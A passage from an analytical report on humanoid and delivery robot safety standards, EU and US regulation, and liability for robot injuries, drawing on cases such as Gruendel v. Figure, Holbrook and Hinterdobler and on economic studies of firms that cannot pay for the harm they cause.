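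An arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts, carrying a gripper and workpiece that together weigh 5 kilograms, has an effective mass, m_R, of 10 + 5 = 15 kilograms. For the chest, m_H is 40 kilograms, so μ is about 10.9 kilograms. The stiffness k is 25,000 newtons per metre, so v = 280/√(10.9 × 25,000), or about 0.54 metres per second.

| Body part | Force limit for a brief impact | Stiffness | Effective mass | Maximum speed of this arm |
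|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 280 N | 25,000 N/m | 40 kg | 0.54 m/s |
| Hand | 280 N | 75,000 N/m | 0.6 kg | 1.35 m/s |

A robot arm may move faster near a hand because a hand is light and bounces away when struck. If the hand is resting on a table, it can't bounce away, and the calculation that permits the higher speed no longer applies.

The pressure limit can lower the maximum speed further. For a brief impact on the breastbone, the limit is 240 newtons per square centimetre. A gripper edge that touches only half a square centimetre reaches that pressure at 120 newtons, which reduces the maximum speed to 0.23 metres per second.

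With separate suppliers, the information for this calculation comes from several companies. The manufacturer knows the mass of the arm, the integrator knows the shape of the gripper, and the employer knows whether people lean over the table. A mistake by one of them can make the speed wrong, but each can question the others' numbers. An integrated firm has most of this information itself. It still needs to know who will be near the robot, which is hardest to predict in a home. The Mainz volunteers were all adults, but a home may include a toddler whose head is level with the robot's hand.

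### When cutting the power is dangerous

Pressing the emergency stop on a typical factory arm cuts power to its motors, and brakes hold the arm in place so that it does not fall on a worker. A two-legged humanoid balances by constantly adjusting its motors, so cutting the power makes it fall over.

A 60-kilogram humanoid that collapses, dropping its centre of mass 0.8 metres, releases about 470 joules. Under the 2016 limits, a brief impact may transfer only about 1.6 joules to a person's chest, roughly 1/300 of that. Somebody underneath would absorb only part of the fall's energy, but a small fraction would be enough to exceed the limit.

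A humanoid can also exceed the force limit by walking into someone. The formula includes only half of an arm's moving mass because the arm's base is bolted to the floor, but a humanoid's whole body moves when it walks. If the same 60-kilogram robot walked into a person's chest at 1 metre per second, the force would be about 775 newtons, almost three times the limit. To stay within the limit, it could walk no faster than 0.36 metres per second.

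Agility Robotics, an American humanoid maker, used to keep its robots behind barriers. Its new model, Digit 5, detects nearby people and then stops or sits down, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Sitting down is sensible, but it takes time. If it takes two seconds, a worker walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.2 metres, so the robot has to detect her well before she is within reach. Sitting also needs power, working motors and working software, and the robot may not be able to sit if one of those has failed. Designers can allow for this with a backup battery or a separate safety computer, or by avoiding legs, as in Hexagon's wheeled AEON, which BMW planned to test in Leipzig.

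### The gap that the humanoid standard is meant to fill

The published standards do not fit humanoid robots in workplaces well. ISO 10218 covers a humanoid's arms in a factory but not the hazards it creates by moving around. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that have to balance, and ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, does not deal with industrial workplaces. MTA, a British manufacturing trade association, gave these gaps as reasons for a new standard when it invited comments on the proposal in 2025.

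| Document | What it covers | What it leaves out | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robot arms and their installations | Hazards of moving around, homes, public places | Published in 2025 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public | Homes, public places, robots that a person steers entirely | Committee draft in June 2026 |
| ISO 26058-1 | Other mobile robots in such workplaces | Balancing robots | Working draft |
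| ISO 13482 | Service robots in personal and commercial use | Industrial workplaces | 2014 edition published, replacement in final approval in June 2026 |

The draft standard ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include humanoids, four-legged robots and balancing robots on wheels. The draft does not apply to a robot whose speed and direction are controlled solely by a person, so the same humanoid could be outside its scope while a remote worker steers it and inside once a model controls it.

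Work on the standard began in July 2025 and should take three years, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. On that schedule, it would be published in mid-2028. Novanta, a supplier with members in the working group, says the group wants to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. That makes sense while designs are changing quickly, but it leaves more to each manufacturer's judgment. ISO plans a separate Part 2 on integration. Until Part 2 is published, integrators that install balancing robots will have no dedicated standard to follow, and customers will have no agreed list of documents to demand.

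Household humanoids come under ISO 13482. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, such as machines that fetch objects for people, help them walk or carry them. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* extends the scope to professional and commercial service robots and addresses the conditions under which robots and people touch. A humanoid that moves from a factory to a kitchen therefore comes under a different standard, even if its body and model stay the same. ISO is drafting common requirements for industrial and service robots, which could reduce the differences between the standards.

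In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation for the standards organisation ASTM, Prather adds emotional influence and contact with untrained users to the list of gaps, which also includes falling. Unlike a worker who has learned where the robot's zone ends, a visitor to a house may try to shake its hand.

### The EU's Machinery Regulation

European law makes more of this compulsory. From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive and applies in every member state without national legislation. It covers most robots at work and at home, but not cars. It requires a manufacturer to assess the risks, meet its safety requirements, keep technical documentation, and sign a declaration that the machine complies. A firm that builds machines for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so Tesla would have these duties even for a robot it built and used only in its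 own European factory.

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but an outside body must check a few categories, two of which concern AI. The first is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The second is machines with such systems built in, for which the outside body checks only those systems. Both categories cover only AI that performs a safety function, meaning that its failure could endanger people.

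If a humanoid's trained model decides how to fold a towel while a simple separate controller limits the arm's speed and force, the manufacturer can probably certify its own robot, because the safety function is in the controller. If the trained model also has to recognise a child and stop the arm, outside certification may be compulsory. Agility plans to expand in Europe early in 2027, and its Digit 5 robot uses AI to detect people. Whether Digit 5 needs an outside certificate would depend on how far its protective stop relies on that AI, and on what "self-evolving" means. The term clearly covers a system that keeps learning after the sale, but it is less clear whether it covers a model that stopped learning before it left the factory.

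The cost of certification gives manufacturers a reason to keep trained models out of safety functions. This is mostly good, since a simple speed limiter is much easier to test. But a speed limiter can't detect that the arm is holding boiling water, and a firm might also leave out a useful AI feature to avoid the cost of certifying it.

The Regulation also requires a machine to log the safety software versions installed after its sale and to keep that log for five years. Machines with self-evolving safety systems must also record data on the system's safety decisions and keep it for a year. The Product Liability Directive does not require companies to create evidence, so these logs could be important evidence for someone like the Hungarian woman in the earlier example. However, they are meant to show regulators that the machine complies, and a firm might object to their use in a lawsuit.

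Under the Regulation, anyone who changes a machine after its sale can become its manufacturer if the original manufacturer did not plan the change and it adds enough risk to require new protective measures. A factory that installs another company's AI model on a robot could therefore take on the manufacturer's duties. An integrated firm does not trigger this rule with updates it planned, but its robots must still be safe.

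Manufacturers can use a European standard to show they meet the Regulation. If the European Commission has listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the requirements the standard covers. Without a finished standard for balancing robots, a humanoid maker has to justify more of its design from its own risk assessment, often without outside review before the sale.

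### Gruendel v. Figure AI

Much therefore depends on the people inside a robot company who assess its risks. Robert Gruendel did that job at Figure from October 2024 until the company fired him on 2 September 2025. He sued on 21 November in federal court in northern California. Mike Kalil's *'Skull-Cracking Force'*, a blog post on the complaint, sets out his main allegations:

- In impact tests, the Figure 02 robot produced more than 20 times the force at which people feel pain, and more than enough to fracture an adult's skull.
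- A malfunctioning robot cut a gash a quarter of an inch deep in a steel refrigerator door and narrowly missed an employee.
- Figure gave up the certification of its emergency stop, and removed a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.
- Employees stood near the robots without the required barriers, training or reliable emergency stops.

The complaint apparently uses a pain threshold, as the 2016 limits do. If that threshold was the 130-newton limit for the forehead, the robot's force exceeded 2,600 newtons. The test conditions would also matter, because a developer may run a robot at maximum speed to find out what it can do. A robot that can produce such forces might still be safe if a reliable limiter prevented them near people. Gruendel's other allegations, about the emergency stop and the missing barriers, therefore matter.

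*Engineer says he was fired after warning* (Ngo, 2025) also reports Gruendel's claims that he wrote a detailed safety plan, that Figure showed it to two potential investors, and that the company "gutted" it in September after they had invested. The funding round valued Figure at $39 billion. Investors can demand a safety plan before they pay, but afterwards they have less leverage and a financial interest in a quick launch.

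Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson said that the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would discredit his claims in court. Gruendel says he was told at the time that the reason was a "change in business direction", and that he had received a raise and a positive review weeks earlier. The two explanations are hard to reconcile, which helps his retaliation claim but is much weaker evidence that the robot was dangerous. He has an interest in making the company look reckless, and in June 2025 he publicly praised its "safety-forward approach" in a post about its battery. That praise is also weak evidence, since he would have risked his job by criticising his employer on LinkedIn.

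California law gives the whistleblower some help. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025) explains that if an employer fires somebody within 90 days of a complaint about working conditions, the court presumes retaliation unless the employer rebuts it. The case appears to be pending, and no court seems to have ruled on the allegations.

If Gruendel wins, the court will award him money for losing his job, but it won't order Figure to restore the safety plan. The public might never have heard of the impact tests if Figure hadn't fired him. Discovery may reveal more about the tests, unless the parties settle first or the judge keeps the evidence confidential.

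If the allegations are true, Figure's safety engineer, Gruendel, found the dangers and the company overruled him. An integrator or a customer can also give in to commercial pressure, but Figure can't fire BMW's safety staff. An outside laboratory's certificate for the emergency stop would have been another independent check, and a business customer could have asked why it had lapsed. Gruendel's warnings concerned household robots as well as Figure's own workers, and a family buying a robot would be much less likely to ask about its certificate.

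Tesla faces a similar dispute over its driverless taxis. In July 2026 a fired manager sued the company, alleging that it had overextended the safety operators who oversaw the cars (Campbell (2026), in *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'*). The company's own records could confirm or refute the manager's allegations, as with Gruendel's.

American aviation law protects some internal safety staff. The Federal Aviation Administration lets employees of Boeing and other manufacturers approve parts of their employers' aircraft on its behalf. In 2020, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, Congress barred managers from interfering with that work. A similar rule for robots would need a regulator to appoint the engineers and hear their complaints, but no US agency now approves humanoids before they go on sale.

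## Robot injuries at work, at home and on the pavement

Robert Gruendel alleged that Figure's employees stood near its robots without the required barriers. If a robot had injured one of them, that employee probably couldn't have sued Figure for damages. Under workers' compensation, injured employees receive fixed benefits without having to prove that anyone was careless. In return, they usually lose the right to sue their employer, a rule called the workers' compensation bar. Texas is unusual in letting private employers opt out, and injured workers can sue those that do.

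Workers' compensation benefits are far smaller than a jury's award for a serious injury. According to *The power press exception to the WC exclusive remedy rule* (Butler, 2025), a Californian worker can receive up to about $1,625 a week for temporary disability, for at most 104 weeks, or about $169,000 in total. Permanent disability pays $290 a week, and more if the worker is totally disabled. The employer also covers medical treatment and up to $11,000 of retraining, but not pain and suffering. For a cut hand this is a reasonable bargain, because the worker is paid without having to sue.

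### Suing the company that made the robot

The bar on suing an employer does not protect the other companies involved. In 1979 a one-ton robotic arm hit Robert Williams in the head and killed him at a Ford plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. A jury awarded his family $10 million against the robot's manufacturer, according to *Liability in robotics* (Mitchell, 2018). Lawyers for badly injured factory workers still take this route, collecting benefits from the employer and suing the robot maker or the integrator under product liability law. The suit also gives them discovery, which they can use to find out why the robot moved.

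### When the employer built the robot

If a humanoid robot injures a worker in its maker's factory, the maker is also the employer. The closest precedent is the California Court of Appeal's *Shook v. Jacuzzi* (1976). International Manufacturing Company had designed and built a machine for making car wheels, which it used only in its own plant. The machine injured two workers, who collected workers' compensation and then sued. They argued that the company owed them damages as the machine's manufacturer, even if it was protected from suit as their employer. Lawyers call this the "dual capacity" argument.

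The court rejected the argument because workers' compensation replaces every other liability of the employer. It added that product liability didn't apply, since the company had never sold such a machine and was only an "occasional or casual manufacturer". A humanoid robot maker would find it harder to claim that description. Tesla, for example, planned to place its Optimus robots outside its own factories by late 2026, according to CLM, a magazine for insurance claims professionals. But the workers' compensation bar would protect Tesla even if it weren't a casual manufacturer.

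The workers could still sue an outsider named Harmsworth, who had allegedly helped to design the wheel machine. A worker injured by a humanoid robot could likewise sue the vendor of a faulty motor, but might have nobody to sue if the fault lay in a model that the employer had trained in-house.

In *Bell v. Industrial Vangas* (1981), the Supreme Court of California let an employee sue his employer as a manufacturer under the dual capacity doctrine. A fire had injured him while he was delivering the company's gas to a customer. The legislature narrowed the doctrine the next year, as Advocate magazine's *Going beyond Workers' Compensation for injured employees* recounts.

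Section 3602 of California's Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces, contains a narrow exception. An employee can sue over a defective product that the employer made if the employer sold, leased or otherwise transferred it for payment to an independent third person, who then provided it for the employee's use. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 2803. Employer's Defective Product* (2023), a model jury instruction, quotes a 1992 appeal decision on the last condition. Somebody must have given the worker the product to accomplish a task, and she must have come into contact with it much as a consumer would.

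Suppose a worker in California is employed by a firm that makes humanoids, and a defective one injures her.

| Situation | Can she sue her employer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The robot works on the firm's own production line and has never left it | No | The firm never sold or leased it |
| The firm sells the same model to the public, but the robot that hits her is one it kept | Probably not | The exception appears to concern the particular robot that injured her |
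| The firm leases a robot to a warehouse, whose staff give it to her to move boxes when she visits | Probably | An independent customer provided the robot for her to use |
| She goes to the warehouse to repair the leased robot and it falls on her | Doubtful | She was working on the robot, not using it as a customer would |
| The firm sells its robots to an independent bank and leases them back | Arguable | The wording seems to fit, but a court may think the bank provided only the money |

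So a firm could sell thousands of humanoid robots and still be safe from lawsuits by the employees who test its prototypes, although they probably face more danger than any customer.

The other exceptions help even less. An employee can sue over a willful physical assault by the employer, which would cover a manager who deliberately made a robot hit someone but almost certainly not one who ignored a safety engineer's warnings. She can also sue if the employer fraudulently conceals her injury and its connection with her work, but only for the extra harm caused by the concealment. For example, a firm might be liable if her condition got worse after it told her that nothing had touched her, when it knew from its logs that a blow had probably fractured her skull.

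California also allows suits over power presses that lack a required guard. A power press shapes material with a die, so a humanoid robot does not qualify. Courts apply this exception strictly. Business Insurance's *Appeals court tosses civil suit over worker death* describes the case of Fernando Santiesteban, who died at a pistachio plant in 2011 when another worker accidentally started the machine Santiesteban was maintaining. His widow argued that the machine was a power press, but she lost.

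California increases a worker's benefits by half if the employer's serious and wilful misconduct caused the injury. For a worker who receives the maximum temporary disability benefits, the increase would be $84,500.

Hiring the worker through a contractor doesn't necessarily expose the firm either. In *Young v. ByteDance Inc* (2022), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the plaintiffs sued TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance, instead of their own employers. The judge applied the workers' compensation bar anyway. A contractor's worker can avoid the bar by showing that the hiring company kept control over the work and used that control carelessly. A robot firm that sets the procedures for its test floor might well fall within this exception.

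Workers' compensation officials need to know whether an injury happened at work and how bad it is, but not normally why the robot's model misclassified an arm as a box. When the employer also built the robot, the worker may therefore never obtain the evidence that a product liability suit would have produced, and workers injured later may not have it either.

### Holbrook and the separate suppliers

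Wanda Holbrook's employer, Ventra Ionia, paid her husband, William, workers' compensation until April 2016, then stopped, arguing that she had been acting outside the scope of her employment when the robot killed her. He complained to the state agency, and Ventra settled for $125,000, according to the November 2020 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*. Ventra's argument was risky because an employer that proves it may also lose the protection of the bar on injury suits against employers.

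In March 2017 William sued the robot makers FANUC and Nachi; the welding company Lincoln Electric; Flex-N-Gate, which had ordered the line; and Prodomax, which had built it. Mitchell reported that by 2018 all five were blaming Wanda. The robot maker that showed it was the wrong company to sue remained a defendant until August 2019, nearly two and a half years after the suit began, according to Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*.

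Flex-N-Gate argued that it wasn't liable either way. If it was a separate company from Ventra, it wasn't responsible for what Ventra's employees had done. If the two were really one company, then it was her employer, and the bar on suing employers protected it. Judge Jarbou refused to dismiss the claims on that basis, because William had found evidence that Flex-N-Gate's own employees had helped to test and set up the line. The claims against the company still failed ten months later, because it had neither made nor sold the line.

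That left Prodomax, which had foreseen workers climbing between zones. On one side, the wall stood only 37 inches above a platform, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan. In September 2021 the judge did not decide whether the line was as safe as anyone could reasonably expect. No verdict or settlement with Prodomax seems to be public, so the only publicly known payment is the $125,000 from Ventra.

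Litigation against the separate suppliers took four and a half years, which is a drawback of dividing up the work. But the suit forced Prodomax's engineering manager to explain under oath what the walls were for, and it revealed how the door controls worked. If Ventra had built the line itself, William would have received his benefits but probably never had the chance to question anyone.

### Hinterdobler v. Tesla and FANUC

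On 22 July 2023 Peter Hinterdobler, a robotics technician, was helping a Tesla engineer take apart a FANUC robot at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California. As the engineer tried to remove a motor from the base, the arm suddenly swung free and knocked Hinterdobler unconscious. *Tesla factory technician sues for $51 million* (Rohrlich, 2025) describes his complaint, which attributes the force of the blow to the arm's own power and a counterbalance of about 8,000 pounds. Hinterdobler alleges that Tesla had moved the robot to an unsuitable area and hadn't made sure it was secure and without power. He accuses FANUC of careless design and poor instructions.

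The injury apparently had nothing to do with AI, but it is typical of robot accidents because Hinterdobler, like Holbrook, was working on a machine when it moved.

He filed the suit exactly two years after the accident, just inside California's usual deadline. He says that Tesla has video of the accident but won't let him see it, and that the company introduced new safety procedures afterwards.

Hinterdobler was very probably a Tesla employee, since Manufacturing Dive and Rohrlich both describe him as a former one. Tesla has asked the court to dismiss the claims against it under the workers' compensation bar, but that alone doesn't prove it employed him, because companies that hire contractors can sometimes use the bar too, as ByteDance did. If he was an employee, his claim against Tesla will probably fail. Leaving a robot unsecured is evidence of carelessness, not assault, and he doesn't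 appear to accuse Tesla of hiding the injury from him. There seems to be no public ruling on the motion, and the case appears to be pending.

The bar on suing an employer doesn't protect FANUC. Hinterdobler is seeking $51 million, of which $21 million is for economic losses ($7 million for medical care, $9 million for earnings and $5 million for household services) and $30 million is for pain, suffering and emotional distress. California juries can assign a share of the blame to an employer even when it can't be sued. The robot maker then owes all the economic losses but only its own share of the rest. Hypothetically, if a jury accepted every figure and put 60% of the blame on Tesla and 40% on FANUC, FANUC would owe $33 million under this rule, made up of the full $21 million for economic losses and $12 million of the rest.

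| Situation | Damages he could collect, before any adjustment for benefits |
|---|---|
| He can sue both companies | $51 million |
| The bar protects Tesla | $33 million from FANUC ($21 million plus 40% of $30 million) |
| The bar protects Tesla, and the jury finds FANUC's robot sound | Nothing beyond workers' compensation |
| Tesla had built the robot itself | Nothing beyond workers' compensation |

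FANUC has a good argument that Tesla caused the accident by moving the robot and taking it apart badly. So even when an outside company made the robot, a worker can end up with only workers' compensation benefits, but he can ask a jury to decide who caused the accident.

### What OSHA does after an injury

Employers must tell OSHA about a death at work within eight hours. They have 24 hours to report an amputation, the loss of an eye or an injury that puts a worker in hospital. About half the states, including California and Michigan, run their own agencies with similar rules. Most employers only have to record less serious injuries in their own log.

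OSHA can send an inspector, but it often asks the employer to investigate and report back. An employer that built the robot may then be the only organisation examining it. If OSHA finds a violation, it can fine the employer and require it to remove the hazard. The maximum federal fine in 2025 was $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one. An employer that contests the citation generally doesn't have to remove the hazard until the dispute ends.

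After Holbrook's death, investigators found that Ventra hadn't been using lockout, which means locking a machine so that nobody can restart it during repairs. Food Manufacturing reported a $7,000 penalty. Any order after such an accident applies to the employer's workplace, so other factories with similar robots can carry on as before unless the manufacturer or integrator warns them.

Some injuries get very little attention. In 2021 a robot at Tesla's factory in Austin reportedly pinned an engineer against a wall and dug its claws into his back and arm. A colleague hit the emergency stop, and the engineer fell down a scrap metal chute. Tesla reported a "laceration, cut or open wound" to the county, but Fortune (2023) couldn't establish whether any federal agency had responded. OSHA inspected the factory only once in 2021 and once in 2022.

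### Counting the injuries

A 2024 study cited by Manufacturing Dive searched employers' severe injury reports to OSHA and found 77 robot accidents with 93 injuries between 2015 and 2022, or about ten accidents a year. According to Humanoid Liability's *Tesla Factory Robotics Injuries*, a page on a lawyer-referral site, fixed robots caused 54 of the accidents and mobile robots caused 23. Fixed robots mostly cut off fingers or fractured heads and torsos, while mobile robots mostly broke legs and feet.

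The true number must be higher. The reports cover only the states where federal OSHA regulates private employers, so Hinterdobler's accident in California would not appear among them. They also omit injuries that don't require a hospital stay, except amputations and the loss of an eye. A search finds only accidents in which the employer called the machine a robot or something similar.

Larry Layne, of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, searched the government's census of fatal work injuries for robot-related words and found 41 deaths between 1992 and 2017, most of them involving fixed robots. Mitchell gives an older OSHA figure of 30 robot-related deaths in 30 years, compared with about 5,000 workplace deaths of all kinds each year. Layne's count is probably better, because the census covers every state and combines several kinds of record for each death.

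About one and a half deaths a year is a small number, but nobody knows how many hours people spent near robots, so the risk per hour can't be calculated. Most robots in that period worked behind fences, so the counts will be a poor guide to the risk from humanoids, which firms are building to work among people.

### Robots in the home

CLM reports that 1X Technologies already sells a humanoid robot for the home, called NEO, for $20,000 or $499 a month, and that it does 60% to 70% of its work by itself. For the rest, an operator in California controls the robot through a headset and can see into the customer's home. Ian Stewart, the lawyer who wrote the article, thinks failure to warn may be the easiest claim for someone injured by such a robot. A maker should tell buyers when the robot might topple, for example, or if it can't reliably distinguish a child from an adult.

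Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must report a product to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that it has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. A company that isn't sure can take about ten working days to investigate. Manufacturers must also report a model if three lawsuits over deaths or grievous injuries end in settlements or wins for the plaintiffs within a fixed two-year period.

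The maker of a home robot doesn't automatically have to report a single injury, whereas a driverless taxi company would have to report hitting a cyclist. If a NEO broke a customer's cheekbone, 1X would first have to judge whether the injury suggested a defect or a serious risk. Company reports to the CPSC are generally confidential by law until the company agrees to a remedy or the CPSC starts a case. Consumers can file their own reports on SaferProducts.gov, a public website where the company can comment.

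A shop that sells the robot also hears complaints and has its own duty to report. A firm that builds the robot, sells it online and handles every complaint is the only company with that duty. It also has the best information, because it can see from its logs how many other robots have swung an arm in the way a customer reported.

The treadmill maker Peloton, which sold its machines directly to customers, shows how such a firm can fail to report a hazard promptly. By the time it reported the problem with its Tread+ in March 2021, it knew of more than 150 incidents in which the machine had pulled in people, pets or objects, including one in which a child died. The CPSC warned the public that April. Peloton called the warning misleading, but recalled the treadmills three weeks later. In 2023 it agreed to pay a penalty of about $19 million, mostly for reporting late.

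The CPSC chooses which injuries to investigate. It can order a recall, but only after a formal hearing, so it usually negotiates one. In the Peloton case, its public warning was probably more effective than the threat of an order.

### The suit against Starship

Starship Technologies builds small delivery robots and runs them on university campuses. In the autumn of 2023 Trudy Perez, then 73, was working as a parking attendant in a garage at Arizona State University. She says a Starship robot crossed in front of her, then reversed and knocked her down when she walked behind it. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that she is suing the company for failing to operate the robot safely.

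The campus police investigated and reported that the robot drove away and then reversed a second time, and that Starship gave them the robot's video. The officer noted a cut on her arm. Doctors later diagnosed a spinal fracture, and Starship may dispute that the robot caused it. The fracture's absence from the police report is not very strong evidence for the company, because an officer can't see a fractured vertebra.

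Josh Kolsrud, a lawyer, told KYMA that Arizona law requires remote human monitoring of delivery robots and at least $100,000 of insurance on each one. So the case may depend partly on whether the software or an employee made the robot reverse. If an employee did, Perez could claim ordinary negligence. If the software did, she could ask why the person monitoring the robot didn't stop it, particularly the second time. The police have the video, but only Starship is likely to have a record of the robot's commands.

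Perez was at work when the robot hit her, so she may also have been entitled to workers' compensation. She can sue Starship because it wasn't her employer. If the same robot had knocked down a Starship technician in the company's depot, the technician would probably have had to accept workers' compensation instead of suing.

No federal agency clearly covers this kind of accident. NHTSA regulates vehicles made mainly for public roads, and the CPSC regulates products that people buy or use as consumers, which probably don't include a robot that a company runs for itself. OSHA might investigate an injury to a worker like Perez, but not one to a student walking past. State law and city permits fill some of the gap, and a city can require incident reports as a condition of a permit.

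### Whether the terms of use bind the injured person

Robot companies would often prefer private arbitration to a public trial. An arbitration clause usually binds a customer who agreed to clearly displayed terms, as in the Cruise passenger's case in California. A clause hidden in the packaging is much less likely to be enforced. In 2017 a federal appeals court let a buyer of a Samsung phone sue in court because he had never agreed to an arbitration clause printed in a booklet in the box.

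Integrated firms are better placed to use arbitration clauses against customers because they often sell directly. In July 2025 the California Supreme Court ruled that Ford couldn't use an arbitration clause in the contracts between its dealers and their customers. Those cases concerned warranties, but a robot maker that sells through shops could face the same problem with injury claims. Tesla sells cars itself and puts an arbitration clause in its order agreement.

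Other people in the house usually haven't agreed to any terms, so a guest whom the robot hits can generally go to court unless her claim depends on the buyer's contract. Courts disagree about whether a parent's agreement binds a child. A company normally can't hold a passer-by to terms she never accepted, so Perez should be free to sue in court if she had no account with Starship.

Many passers-by are also customers, and a company might argue that the terms they accepted as customers require them to arbitrate an injury claim. In 2024 a New Jersey appeals court sent a couple's suit over a crash in an Uber to arbitration because someone, apparently their daughter while ordering food, had accepted the company's new terms on the wife's phone. A student who uses Starship's app at lunchtime might face the same argument if one of its robots knocked her down that evening. *Arizona Woman Sues Food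 Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) reports that a New Jersey cyclist plans to sue Uber and an autonomous vehicle company over a robot that allegedly hit him. If he has an Uber account, Uber could try to rely on its terms, but the robot company would have to show that the terms protect it too.

The duties after an injury in the United States depend heavily on where the machine was.

| Place | Who must report | Who investigates | Who can order a fix |
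|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Companies named in NHTSA's order, within five days for serious crashes | Police, NHTSA and, in selected cases, the NTSB | NHTSA, through a recall; some states can also suspend a permit |
| Workplace | The employer, within 8 hours for a death and 24 hours for a severe injury | OSHA or the state agency, though it may ask the employer to investigate | OSHA or the state agency, for that employer only |
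| Home | The maker, importer, distributor and shop, within 24 hours of learning of a reportable hazard | The CPSC, in cases it selects | The CPSC, after a hearing if the company refuses |
| Pavement | Nobody under a general federal rule; a state or city may require it | Usually the police | No federal agency clearly; a state or city may be able to withdraw permission to operate |

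## How subsidiaries, sales and insurance change who pays

Starship builds and operates its delivery robots, so Trudy Perez has one obvious company to sue. Starship could change that without altering the robots by moving its Arizona fleet into a subsidiary that owns little else, hiring a contractor to run the robots, or selling them to the university. An integrated firm can choose how many legal entities to divide its business into, and the prospect of paying damages may affect that choice.

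### Subsidiaries

Limited liability means that shareholders, including parent companies, can normally lose only what they invested. If a subsidiary owes an injured cyclist $10 million and has $2 million, the parent doesn't have to pay the rest. The cyclist can ask a court to "pierce the corporate veil" and make the parent pay, but courts rarely agree unless the parent failed to treat the subsidiary as a separate company, left it with too little money or used it for fraud.

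It is usually easier to sue a parent company for its own acts than for its subsidiary's. In 2025 Texas issued the ride-hailing licence for Tesla's taxis to a subsidiary, Tesla Robotaxi LLC. That probably won't protect the parent from a product claim, because the parent makes the cars and trains the model. The distinction matters more for Alphabet, which owns Waymo but leaves the driving system to it. Jenifer Hanki is suing both, and Alphabet can answer that it is only a shareholder. As long as Waymo can pay its own debts, that defence hardly affects her.

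The law professors Hansmann and Kraakman argued in 1991 that limited liability should not cover injuries to outsiders. Under their proposal, each shareholder would pay a proportionate share of any damages the company couldn't cover. A bank can charge a risky subsidiary more interest, but a cyclist hit by one of its cars had no chance to negotiate with the company beforehand. American corporate law still limits shareholders' liability for such injuries.

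### Contractors and indemnities

A firm can also hand part of the work to a contractor, as Waymo did with its Phoenix depots. Its liability for the contractor's mistakes depends largely on how much control it keeps over the work, as with remote staff. An indemnity clause determines which company bears the loss.

Suppose a depot company signs an indemnity, promising to cover a taxi firm's losses from bad maintenance. A technician misses a dirty lens, and as a result the car hits a cyclist, who collects $10 million from the taxi firm. The taxi firm bills the depot company, which can pay only $3 million. The cyclist keeps her full compensation, and the taxi firm bears the other $7 million. Because of this risk, large firms often require their contractors to carry insurance as well as sign an indemnity.

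### A firm with too little to lose

An operator with few assets is also likely to be less careful. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses firms that could cause more harm than they can pay for. Let x be the amount a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and L the harm. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. A strictly liable firm whose assets, y, are smaller than L minimises x + p(x)y instead, because it can't lose more than it has.

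Suppose a delivery-robot company has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 million injury. Better sensors would cost $60,000 a year and cut the chance to 0.2%. They would prevent $80,000 of expected harm a year, so the company ought to buy them.

| Company's assets (all figures invented) | Expected yearly saving under strict liability | Expected yearly saving under negligence | Does it buy the sensors? |
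|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $80,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
| $7 million | $56,000 | $70,000 | Only under negligence |
| $2 million | $16,000 | $20,000 | No |

A negligence rule gives the company a stronger incentive because a careful company owes nothing, even if an accident happens. Installing the sensors therefore removes its entire 1% risk of having to pay. This assumes courts can tell whether the company was careful, which is optimistic when a trained model is involved.

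Companies with few assets also have little reason to insure themselves. In Shavell's example, a firm with $30,000 in assets faces a possible liability of $100,000. If it buys full coverage, 70% of its premium pays for losses it could not have paid itself.

### What companies did when liability rose

Economists have tested whether heavier liability makes large firms pass dangerous work to small ones. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied risks such as workplace exposures that cause disease many years later, when a small company that did the dangerous work may have closed. They used a regression to explain the entry of small firms into the US economy between 1967 and 1980, and connected the pattern to changes in liability rules in the early 1970s. They estimated that the incentive to evade liability had increased the number of small corporations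 by roughly 20%. Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, also found that firms exposed to claims over such hazards were less likely to be vertically integrated.

The 20% figure is an inference from where small firms appeared, and other changes in those years, such as new safety regulation, may explain some of it. The finding also applies poorly to most robot injuries. A broken cheekbone, for example, happens immediately, while the company that ran the robot is still in business. The closest parallel is a start-up that licenses a robot model with a hidden flaw, which could injure someone years later, after the start-up has closed.

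*Liability and Organizational Choice* (Brooks 2002) found the opposite response in oil shipping. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. The next year Congress raised federal liability limits and let states set their own, and most coastal states imposed no limit. Industry observers predicted that the big oil companies would leave shipping to small operators with old ships and little money.

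Brooks obtained US Army Corps of Engineers records of domestic crude shipments for about 20 of the largest oil companies. Their share was 28.8% in 1989, 62.2% in 1990 and 66.7% in 1996. He compared this with Britain, where the law had not changed. Between 1989 and 1990, the big companies' domestic tanker shipments rose 114% in the United States and 12% in Britain, where they soon fell back.

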